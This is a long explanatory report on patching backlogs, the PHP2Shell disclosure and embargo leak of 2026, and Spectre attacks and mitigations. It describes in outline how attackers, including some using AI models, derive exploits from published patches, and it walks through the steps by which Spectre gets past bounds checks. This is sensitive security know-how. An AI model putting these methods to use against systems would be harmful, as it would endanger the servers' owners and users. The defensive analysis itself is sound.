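The 32-day figure may also cover only flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes Verizon's previous report that way. If so, some of the rise from 32 days may come from comparing edge-device flaws with all KEV flaws. The drop in the share of flaws fully fixed, from 38 to 26 percent, is safer evidence, since the 38 percent is clearly not the edge-device figure, which was about 54 percent.

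### How 26 percent and 91 percent can both be right

Qualys's *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses more than a billion patching records that the company had studied for Verizon. By Qualys's count, organisations closed 91 percent of KEV flaws in a year for which Verizon reports 26 percent. The figures seem to differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as remediated only when an organisation has fixed it fully. If a company patches an image library on 2,730 of its 3,000 laptops, Qualys would count 91 percent of the instances as closed, and Verizon would count the flaw as not fully remediated.

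Verizon's measure is harsh, because one forgotten laptop can stop a flaw from counting as fixed. But an attacker may need only one laptop to get into the company's network. Qualys finds that the machines that wait longest for patches include forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department. Probably nobody watches these machines closely either.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that, for the instances of flaws that organisations closed, the median time from detection to closure was 9 days in both years. But the total number of instances grew by 78 percent, from 296 million to 527 million, while the number closed grew by 68 percent, so the number still open rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million.

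Qualys also tracked how many instances were still open at fixed times after each flaw entered the KEV catalogue. The last column of the table shows the share of open instances that organisations closed every four weeks, calculated from these figures.

| Days since listing | Open at the start | Open at the end | Closed per four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 28 | 85.8% | 35.0% | 59% |
| 28 to 91 | 35.0% | 20.6% | 21% |
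| 91 to 182 | 20.6% | 13.4% | 12% |
| 182 to 280 | 13.4% | 9.7% | 9% |
| 280 to 364 | 9.7% | 9.0% | 2% |

In the first four weeks, organisations closed more than half of the open instances. By the end of the year they were closing about 2 percent every four weeks. Qualys thinks that normal work will never fix most of the instances left at that point, because they are on old or critical systems or on machines whose owner is unclear. These rates combine data from thousands of organisations, so a typical organisation's may differ. They also cover only flaws that attackers have used, and organisations probably close ordinary flaws more slowly. BetaNews' *Vulnerability backlogs are too time-consuming to address* describes a survey in which 54 percent of respondents had patched less than half of their backlog.

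Even at their best, organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV instances in the first week after detection. In IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026), Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, says, "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." He recommends limiting what attackers can reach, for instance by dividing networks into separate parts. Faghani makes a similar case for barriers.

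Qualys agrees about the limit and concludes that only automated patching, which it sells, can raise it. Its own data give some reason to doubt that the limit is fixed. The share of instances still open after 28 days fell from 45 percent to 35 and then 27 over three years, before rising back to 35 in the final year. Some of the early improvement probably came from organisations getting used to the KEV catalogue, which was new in the first of those years. But organisations did get faster when the number of flaws grew less quickly than their ability to fix them.

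### How soon attackers strike

Mandiant, Google's security firm, estimates in a report cited by Qualys that attackers in 2025 first used a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out, compared with one day before in 2024.

The average can be below zero because Google counts days from the patch's release, and attackers use zero-days before a patch exists. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 90 days before its patch, another 5 days before, and three others 10, 20 and 30 days after. The average is minus 7 days, even though attackers first used three of the five flaws after the patch. A few long secret campaigns can lower the average a lot. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers were using 182 days before it became public, and one in the file-compression program WinRAR that they were using 110 days before.

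The average also covers only flaws that attackers have used, since a flaw that nobody attacks has no time to exploitation. It therefore does not mean that attackers have a week's head start on a typical new flaw. Qualys's comparison has the same limit, as it covers 52 KEV flaws with complete attack records. Qualys found that organisations had patched 88 percent of them more slowly than attackers had exploited them, but concedes that these flaws may be better known than most.

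VulnCheck instead measures the median time from a CVE's publication to the flaw's first known exploitation. Cornelißen reports that this was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both are longer than the 43 days organisations typically take to patch, when they finish at all. But for 29 percent of the flaws first exploited in 2025, attacks began on or before the day the CVE was published, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). No patching programme could have prevented those first attacks, although a prompt patch would still protect organisations that attackers had not yet reached.

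Attacks can also begin soon after someone publishes a working demonstration of a flaw. According to Cornelißen, the security firm CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of attacks that used such a demonstration began within 48 hours of its publication.

### Choosing which flaws to patch

Patching late does no harm if nobody ever attacks the flaw. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's estimate of the share of flaws that attackers use has stayed stable at about 1.4 percent. (Mosk's figure, also 1.4 percent, counts only flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure.) An organisation that could identify the exploited flaws would therefore need to patch only about one flaw in seventy, although their number is still growing, from 884 in all of 2025 to 1,363 by mid-November 2026.

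Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws and attackers will use 14 of them. Patching those 14 would make it safer than patching 500 at random, which would probably fix only about 7 of the 14. Patching the 14 would leave a backlog of 986 flaws, though, compared with 500 for random patching, so the size of a backlog can be a poor guide to danger.

Red Hat's *Patch management needs a revolution, part 4* makes the same argument with 25,000 flaws. It suggests that fixing the right 1,000 might prevent as many breaches as fixing them all. Patching the rest would take time for testing and might introduce new bugs. Red Hat sells software and would benefit if customers expected fewer patches, but the low share of exploited flaws supports its argument.

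Organisations have difficulty knowing in advance which flaws attackers will use. By the end of 2025 attackers had used only about 1 percent of that year's CVEs, or roughly 480, so about 400 of the 884 flaws they first used in 2025 must have come from earlier years. An organisation may reasonably postpone a patch and find years later that attackers have started using the flaw.

Organisations can use EPSS, a model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a published flaw in the near future. *The DBIR Confirms the New Bottleneck in Security* (Empirical Security, 2026) recommends combining it with information about an organisation's own systems, a service that Empirical Security sells.

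CISA ordered US federal agencies to patch by risk in June 2026, in a directive called BOD 26-04. For each flaw, an agency has to establish:

- whether the affected system can be reached from the internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the whole attack
- whether a successful attacker would gain partial or full control.

The deadline depends on the answers. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already got in.

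Patching by risk can therefore succeed while the backlog grows, but Verizon's figures suggest that many organisations are not succeeding. A risk-based method would put KEV flaws near the top, yet the share that organisations fully fixed fell by twelve percentage points. Some unpatched machines may still be safe. Qualys says that, even among flaws rated highly exploitable, only a fraction pose a real risk once testers account for an organisation's other defences.

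Pesoli and colleagues' analysis of "bugonomics", the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws, gives another reason to fix known flaws first. They argue that cheaper discovery does not translate directly into more attacks with new flaws, because attackers want the cheapest reliable way in. In 2024 a broker was offering between $5 million and $7 million for a working iPhone zero-day, while a stolen password, a deceived employee or an old flaw on an unpatched server can cost far less. Most of the exploitation that companies suffer therefore does not necessarily involve new flaws, and AI may help defenders most by shortening the time to repair.

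Google counted 90 zero-days in use in 2025, about a tenth of the 884 flaws on VulnCheck's list, although the two organisations count differently. Pesoli and colleagues warn that public records miss some zero-days because skilled attackers use them quietly against a few targets. They also expect AI to speed up the writing of exploits for known flaws, which would leave organisations less time to install existing patches.

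### When the repair does the damage

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release for July 2026. Others put the number at 570, possibly because counts often differ on whether to include flaws that Microsoft had already fixed earlier in the month, or flaws in other developers' code that its products contain, such as the Chromium code in its Edge browser. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

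More patches mean more chances to break something. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 50 a month can expect an outage about every 20 months. If it installs 600 a month, it can expect one about every seven weeks, even if it tests each patch as carefully as before. If it cuts testing to keep up, a larger share of the patches will probably cause outages.

The image library's patch could do harm even if it worked as its maintainer intended. The new version refuses pictures whose size overflows the calculation. A hospital program that opens very large scans in strips, never loading a whole picture at once, might work safely with the old version but fail with the new one. The hospital would then lose the use of its scans to prevent an attack that might never come.

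Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and at least four other organisations. The FAA's outage grounded aircraft for hours. Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received 6.4 million US reports in a week, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on a rush to patch software, and US officials gave the same explanation in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

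There is much less evidence that patching caused individual outages. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents and finds that only the reporting on the NSA's explicitly mentioned work on vulnerabilities. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), but not every upgrade is a security fix. Bank executives told Congress that patching was behind the outages, but they had a reason to prefer that explanation, since it makes an outage look like a side effect of being careful.

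The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Patching could still be responsible, because if many organisations hurry to patch in the same months, they will have more outages in those months, even if the outages are otherwise unrelated. The total number of outages should then be rising, but Downdetector's research chief saw a falling trend and called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence". The NSA's outage is reasonable evidence that urgent patching can take down an important system, but it is unproven that patching caused the whole run of failures.

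Patching by risk should also reduce this kind of harm, because an organisation would rush fewer patches. It would still have to rush the patches for flaws that attackers are already using, and three days leaves little time to test them.

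## The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026

CISA's three-day deadline leaves little time to test a patch, and in October 2026 many people who run websites had only a few hours. On 21 October the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers called PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, updating WordPress or other programs written in PHP did not remove them.

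### A problem PHP's developers had already seen

PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab did the first outside audit of PHP in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer noticed that PHP could mishandle its memory if a request ran out of it at the wrong moment. The team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit this but found no way to do it.

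The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why no fix followed. The security team designed several, but each had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another needed changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays for much of the work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure". Choosing a repair was the slow step, which fits Sistany's view that AI is furthest from fixing flaws in a program's basic design.

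In 2026 the Foundation entered PHP in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit under it. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif soon emailed Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, to ask for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit. The exploit relied on the memory problem from 2024, which OpenAI also reported the same day, 11 August.

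The Foundation then made the fix its top priority and paid several people to work on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The fix came out 71 days after the first report, within the usual 90-day disclosure window. Under the 30-day window that Anthropic will use for serious flaws from January, the details would have been due for publication on 10 September, 41 days before the patch, unless Anthropic agreed to wait.

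### The leak

PHP's developers gave the patch early to organisations that package PHP for others, under an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set time. The embargo failed shortly before the planned release. The dates in the table come from the Foundation, from Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, and from statements by Amazon and other companies that Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*.

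| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the memory flaw |
| 24 August, 18 September | Wiz, a security company, and then OpenAI report further ways to attack it |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
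| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 23 October | Details of another serious PHP flaw become public |
| 25 October | Researchers find signs that attackers have taken over 25 servers |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against a researcher's decoy servers |

The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News by someone who did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post gave the CVE numbers and the range of affected versions and said that the announcement was due on 22 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the planned date was always 21 October. The later date is more likely, because the Foundation says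 it brought the release forward by a day, and Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) quotes the security firm watchTowr as saying that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday, the 22nd.

The PHP project publicly promised to release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, or earlier if the details became public. It could not release them immediately because people were still preparing the packages. One of them was a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The fixes came out twenty minutes early.

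Two companies made the wait more dangerous. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The Foundation believes the video helped other people develop exploits. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, released versions that contained the fix. This protected its customers sooner but let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified the early release, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) rejects this defence. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc because they show that attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws, but Amazon could not tell whether any attempt would have worked on a real server.

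### Updating servers, or switching them off

Companies that run many websites updated quickly. WordPress.com announced about six hours after the release that its sites were protected (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). DreamHost, another hosting company, had patched its whole network by the next day.

People who ran their own servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many budgeting apps, wikis and webmail programs contain their own copy of PHP, with no mention of it. Some of their publishers released fixed versions within hours and others took days, according to Kubisz's *PHP2Shell and Docker* (2026).

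It is hard to say what share of servers got the patch, because version numbers are poor evidence of patching. The security service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses that ran PHP. Only 85,000 of them, under 2 percent, had the newest version available before the emergency release, and at least 758,000 had versions so old that the PHP project no longer fixes them. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. But *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) points out that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 still reports PHP 8.3.6, because Ubuntu copies security fixes into the older version it supports. VirusTotal's figure therefore understates how many servers were up to date, and a later count of the same kind would miss many servers that installed the fix.

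Some organisations switched their sites off until they could install the patch. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The European Union's computer emergency team had advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their applications from the internet. Some administrators tried changing PHP's settings instead, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, said that the only real protection was to update.

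Going offline is a good mitigation if the patch will arrive soon. Suppose a day offline costs a shop $10,000 and a break-in would cost it $1 million. Closing for one day is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 percent. If the patch takes 27 days, closing until it arrives costs $270,000 and is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in in that time is above 27 percent.

PHP's users soon faced a wait this long. Two days after the emergency release, someone published details of another flaw that could let attackers run code on servers. On 19 November, 27 days later, PHP was still preparing the fix, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Few shops could have stayed closed that long, and a hospital or a payment service might not be able to close for even a day.

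### How a patch gives away the flaw

Anyone who compares version 2.3 of the image library with the repaired version will see a new line of code that checks the picture's size. They can guess that version 2.3 fails on very large pictures and attack people who have not updated. The comparison is harder but still possible when only the compiled program is available, which is why the Foundation objected to Chainguard's early release.

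Attackers have done this for decades, but it used to take rare skill and fast work. An AI model can read the change, guess the mistake it corrects and keep testing attacks until one succeeds. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. They gave it fixes Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model could build an attack that read files from the computer of anyone who loaded a web page. It succeeded against six recent versions of the browser.

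Mozilla gave a similar warning about its own patches in October. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla had found signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some flaws that Mozilla had fixed after stronger models discovered them. Mozilla now issues updates weekly and keeps the tests for each fix secret until the patch is out, because a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

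Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code in Firefox and another to escape its sandbox. If Mozilla publishes the two kinds of fix weeks apart, a patch reveals at most one flaw, and the attacker has to find the other without a patch to study. The plan depends on Mozilla's own searches having made such flaws rare. Mozilla has not said when it will start.

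PHP's developers have fewer options because they can't update other people's servers. Their main protection is secrecy before the release, but Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that secrecy no longer works. Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library for handling web traffic. In August he learned privately of a flaw in it that could expose files on a server. He told an AI model roughly what kind of problem to look for, and it found several related flaws. His AI agent then wrote an exploit in under a minute. When he posted the fix publicly for review, his website began receiving attacks of the same type within about ten minutes.

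Attackers constantly try such tricks on websites, so some of those attempts might have come anyway. Madhavapeddy's experiment is stronger evidence, and he also cites a 2024 study of 15 known flaws by Fang and colleagues. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws when it had their published descriptions but only one when it did not, so most of its success depended on knowing where to look. Schneier's post *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) repeats the argument and includes a comment by the programmer Simon Willison that open-source projects need new ways to handle flaws.

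PHP2Shell supports only part of this argument. The forum post revealed little more than that PHP had two very serious flaws, and eleven hours later Amazon was seeing demonstration exploits. But the Foundation checked some exploits on the evening of the leak and found none that worked, and the first confirmed successes came after the patch. The flaws were in PHP's memory handling, and a working attack on them is probably much harder to build than one against cohttp. The embargo also seems to have held for about two months, which gave the developers time to write a difficult fix.

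Embargoes are fragile partly because many people have to know the secret. If 30 organisations receive a patch early and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking information about it, the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent. Sharing the patch with fewer organisations would lower that risk but leave more users waiting for a fix after the release.

### Whether the search started the race

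PHP2Shell had been in PHP for more than a decade, and nobody is known to have attacked it before October 2026. The developers found the flaw in 2024, but this did not lead to attacks because they did not know how an attacker could use it. Calif's exploit did lead to attacks, because it made a fix urgent. The fix had to go to many organisations in advance, word got out, and attackers began looking for the flaw. If nobody had searched PHP for flaws in the summer, hundreds of sites would probably have stayed online on 21 October.

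Leaving the flaw alone might not have been safe for long, though. Calif and OpenAI found the same cause independently, and Wiz reported another way to exploit it within two weeks. If several teams find a flaw at almost the same time, attackers with similar models can probably find it too. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because Calif was working within OpenAI's programme and all three teams had chosen to examine PHP, although attackers also have good reason to examine it.

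The attempt of 17 October could help answer this question, but Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw. If the attacker found it independently, the race would have started without the audits. If someone passed on the secret, the embargo had failed three days before the public leak. In either case, the search gave defenders a head start of about two months. The search probably made the race start sooner, and without it the race might have started much later or not at all.

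### Good work or good luck

By 26 October attackers using over 600 addresses in 70 countries had sent more than 50,000 requests to decoy servers run by a research group in Delft. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys, which he had set up to be easy targets. No mass exploitation had been reported. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency had involved PHP2Shell.

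The security company Dream later said that on 25 October it had found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that used AI and had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. This is serious for the servers' owners, but 25 is a tiny fraction of the millions of servers that run PHP.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that the wave of hacks was "largely averted", and there is a good case that the response averted it. The developers had a fix nearly ready when word of the flaws got out. They released it within a day, governments issued warnings, and the largest hosting companies updated within hours.

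But probably hundreds of thousands of servers were still unpatched, and attackers were clearly trying to break into them, so quick patching is unlikely to be the main reason for the low number of victims. Attackers probably failed to break into more of these servers because the attack was hard to carry out. Steve Bagley, in a video that Tsai cites, explains that it works much better on a quiet test machine than on a busy website, where other visitors' requests disrupt it.

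That difficulty may not last. Trail of Bits, a security firm that also audited PHP, says it has an unreleased exploit that works on ordinary servers under load. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, since attackers who want to keep their access have reason to stay quiet.

The timing was also lucky, because PHP had no finished fix in early September. If the forum post had appeared then, there would have been nothing to release early, and sites that went offline might have had to stay offline for weeks. The Foundation has since tried to make such delays less likely. The security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the Foundation's leaders should now hear much sooner when the fix for a serious flaw is delayed.

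## Spectre, a processor flaw without a complete fix

Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, has no patch that removes it completely, unlike the PHP2Shell flaws. It affects nearly every fast processor because it comes from a technique that gives processors much of their speed. For almost nine years chip makers and software developers have added mitigations, and researchers have found ways around many of them. More maintainers could help the curl team clear its backlog faster, but more staff alone would not remove Spectre, because no chip maker has found a way to remove it completely and keep that speed.

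### How a processor runs ahead

Programs often must check a value before deciding what to do next. If the value is in main memory, reading it can take several hundred clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the result from earlier runs, saves a copy of its working state and starts on the instructions that would follow, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results; otherwise it goes back to the saved state and takes the other path.

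Suppose a check takes 300 cycles and the processor predicts its result correctly 95 times out of 100. A processor that waited for the result would lose 300 cycles on every check, while one that predicted it would lose them only when the prediction was wrong, an average of 15 cycles per check.

Going back to the saved state does not undo changes to the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If an instruction on the wrong path read something from main memory, the copy stays in the cache. Programs can't look inside the cache directly, but they can time how long it takes to read data, and a fast read means the data was used recently. According to *Triosecuris* (2026), a paper on defences against Spectre, such timing can reveal secrets to other programs and even to other computers. Before 2018 designers assumed that discarded work had no effect on security.

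### How Spectre gets past a correct check

Some picture formats include a palette, a numbered list of colours, and store each pixel as a number from the list. Suppose a picture has 16 colours, numbered 0 to 15. Before the image library looks up a colour, it checks that the number is below 16. This check is correct, unlike the library's bad multiplication. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how an attacker can get past a check of this kind:

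1. The attacker gives the library many valid colour numbers, and the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker fills the cache with other data, so that the processor has to fetch the palette's length from slow main memory.
3. The attacker sends a number far above 15. It points to a byte of secret data elsewhere in the program's memory, such as one character of a password. While the processor waits for the palette's length, it predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret byte as if it were a colour.
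4. The library uses the "colour" to choose an entry in another table. If the secret byte is 83, the processor loads entry 83 into the cache.
5. The length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards its work, but entry 83 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries and finds that number 83 is the fast one.

By repeating this, the attacker can read the program's memory one byte at a time. Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes a second on a tablet computer, and the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak. They also wrote a JavaScript version that read private memory from the browser running it, so a malicious web page could attack its visitors. Spectre lets attackers read data but not change it.

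The same paper describes an attack on indirect jumps, which are points where a program looks up the location of its next instruction. The processor predicts these locations too. An attacker can run a program that trains the processor to predict the wrong location when another program reaches an indirect jump. The processor then briefly runs the code at that location, and that code leaks a secret if the attacker has chosen the location well. Specialists call this attack Spectre v2, and most of the later problems have involved it.

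### Why Meltdown was easier to fix

Researchers disclosed a related flaw, Meltdown, at the same time. Processors are supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading the memory of the operating system's kernel. Some Intel processors enforced this rule too late, so instructions that ran early could use forbidden data before the processor stopped them. AMD's processors never had the flaw. Operating systems responded by hiding most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. Intel later removed the flaw in hardware by changing its chips so that instructions could still run early but could no longer use the forbidden data.

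Chip makers can't remove Spectre in the same way, because the processor breaks no rule about memory. The image library is allowed to read all of its own memory, including any password stored there. Only the library's own check prevents the read, and the processor can't distinguish that check from any other, such as one that decides whether to repeat a calculation. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) calls Spectre a fundamental design flaw and not a processor bug, because the chips work as their makers intended.

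### The argument that software can't close the leak

Mcilroy and colleagues worked at Google on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and spent a year attacking it and trying to defend it. Their mathematical model gives a processor hidden states, such as the contents of its cache, and visible states, which programmers are meant to see. Many hidden states can correspond to the same visible state. If a program runs faster in some of these hidden states than in others, anyone who can time the program can tell them apart. The leak therefore comes from optimisation in general, so a chip can leak information even if its design contains no mistakes.

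Browser makers made the clock less precise, but an attacker can repeat a measurement until the difference is large enough to see. If a read from the cache saves 100 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 100 microseconds, then 1,000 repetitions add up to a full tick. Using JavaScript with a coarse clock, the Google team still leaked more than 10 bytes a second. It also found that a web page can build its own precise clock out of memory that two parts of the page share.

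The team then looked for ways to stop the early instructions from reading secrets, but found too many kinds of attack to block one by one. Besides checks on array positions, attackers can exploit checks on the type of an object, on the number of inputs to a function and on where a function should return. In the hardest case, the processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write that is still in progress. If the guess is wrong, the program briefly sees old data. The team wrote that this attack, Variant 4, "defeats everything we could think of". Fixing one part of the problem would have meant redesigning much of V8's compiler, with no guarantee of success.

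The paper concludes that a program in almost any language that offers a clock can read all the memory in its process, the isolated area where the operating system runs a program. The argument is strong for code that shares a process with secrets, because the team had built working attacks. The argument does not rule out software defences, since Chrome's own was a software change that put different sites in different processes. But that defence depends on the processor to keep the processes apart, and later attacks targeted that separation.

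### What the mitigations cost

**Barriers** are instructions that make the processor wait until it knows the result of a check. A compiler can add one after every check, but the program then loses most of the benefit of running ahead.

**Index masking** slows the program less. The library multiplies the colour number by 1 if it is in range and by 0 if it isn't. The processor has to calculate the result instead of predicting it, so an attacker's number 5,000 becomes 0 and the early read fetches a harmless colour. But the multiplication looks unnecessary because the check already refuses bad numbers, so an engineer could remove it by mistake. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed some of the Spectre defences.

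Retpolines protect indirect jumps by replacing each one with a return, an instruction that normally sends the program back to where it came from. The processor predicts returns from a separate list, and the retpoline puts a harmless location at the top of that list.

**Limits on prediction** are built into the processor. They stop the kernel from using predictions that ordinary programs have trained, or erase stored predictions when the computer switches tasks. *PerSpectron* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, reports that early versions slowed programs a lot. Newer chips apply some of the limits automatically.

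Chrome's **site isolation** runs different sites in separate processes. A malicious page may still read everything in its own process, but other sites' data should not be there. Each extra process uses memory.

Mcilroy and colleagues measured several of these in V8 with Octane, a standard JavaScript speed test.

| Mitigation | Attack it covers | Extra running time on Octane |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier after every check | Getting past checks | 180% |
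| Index masking | Getting past checks on array positions | 10% |
| Masking after every kind of check | Getting past checks, including those on types | 19% |
| Retpolines | Misdirected indirect jumps | 52% |

A company that needs 10,000 servers would need 11,000 with index masking and 28,000 with barriers everywhere if its programs slowed down as much as Octane did. Retpolines would slow most programs less than they slowed Octane, because JavaScript uses unusually many indirect jumps. Retpolines on indirect calls slow WebAssembly, another language that browsers run, by at most 2 percent.

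Later defences for Arm processors, which most phones use, have smaller measured slowdowns. Switchpoline, which Bauer presented in 2024, turns indirect jumps into direct ones and slows programs by 1.8 percent on average. Janus, by Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the chips' built-in checks on where programs may jump and slows programs by 3.85 percent. Both figures come from a different speed test, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that defences against indirect-jump attacks now slow programs less than they used to.

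### Nine years of repairs to the repairs

*TONTOU*, a 2026 MIT paper by Trujillo and Yan, traces how researchers kept defeating the defences for indirect jumps. The table combines that history with later findings.

| Year | Attack | Defence it got past | Main response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Retbleed | Retpolines | Intel refills the list of returns; AMD sends kernel returns through one cleaned location | AMD's measure failed in 2023 |
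| 2022 | Branch history injection | Intel's limits on prediction | Linux stops ordinary users loading extended BPF programs | A 2024 attack didn't need such programs |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD's measure against Retbleed | Safe RET, which cleans the list just before each kernel return | Safe RET failed in 2026 |
| 2024 | InSpectre Gadget | The restriction on BPF | The kernel clears the record of recent jumps; newer chips isolate it | Attacks that train the kernel with its own code |
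| 2025 | Training Solo | Separation of kernel and user predictions | A new Intel instruction, chip updates, rearranged kernel code | Some collisions between jumps inside the kernel |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel's limits on prediction | Chip updates from Intel | Machines without the update |
| 2026 | Interrupt injection | Safe RET; Intel's clearing of recent jumps | Linux patch for AMD chips | No new measure for Intel chips |
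| 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | All of Linux's active defences on recent Intel chips | Changes by Linux and Oracle | Possible attacks on Firefox |

Retbleed worked because retpolines relied on returns being safe. When the list of returns runs out, some Intel processors fall back on the predictor that attackers can train. Some AMD processors could mistake a return for an indirect jump and predict it in the same way. AMD processors can also predict a jump where the program has none, and Inception later used this to fill the list of returns with locations that the attacker chose.

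Newer Intel chips keep the kernel's predictions separate from those of ordinary programs, but this defence was incomplete because a prediction also depends on the record of recent jumps. In an attack called branch history injection, an ordinary program fills this record so that the kernel chooses the wrong one of its own predictions. Intel then had the kernel clear the record, and later built protection against the attack into the chip.

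*Training Solo*, a paper by the Amsterdam security group VUSec, showed that separating other programs' predictor training from the kernel's would not stop every Spectre attack, even if the separation were perfect. An attacker can ask the kernel to do ordinary tasks whose jumps train the predictor badly. The processor then mispredicts the kernel's later jumps because of the kernel's own earlier work, so there is no outside training to block. The group read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second. It also found two errors in particular chips, which Intel could correct. VUSec listed no fix for attacks in which two of the kernel's jumps interfere because their addresses look alike, though it had shown only that such attacks could be feasible.

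Other failures came from implementing a sound idea incorrectly. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi found in *Branch Privilege Injection* that Intel's predictor receives its updates late, so if a program switches to the kernel at the right moment, the processor can record the program's prediction as the kernel's. The flaw affected all Intel processors of the previous six years, according to All About Industries' *Systemic Weakness CPU Security Vulnerabilities*. Wikner (2024) described in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* how faulty microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a chip, left some predictions in place after an instruction that should have erased them all. A chip update can correct such errors, but stopping Training Solo's main attacks requires changing the defence itself.

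Spectre is more dangerous in cloud computing because several customers' programs run on one machine. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated an attack called VMScape, in which a customer's virtual machine could influence the processor's predictions for the software that manages it. Kaspersky, a security company, notes that some earlier attacks on such systems assumed the attacker already had malware on the host, which would mean the host was already compromised. VMScape does not require this. Linux now clears the predictor after running a customer's code and before running the management software.

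### Two attacks in 2026

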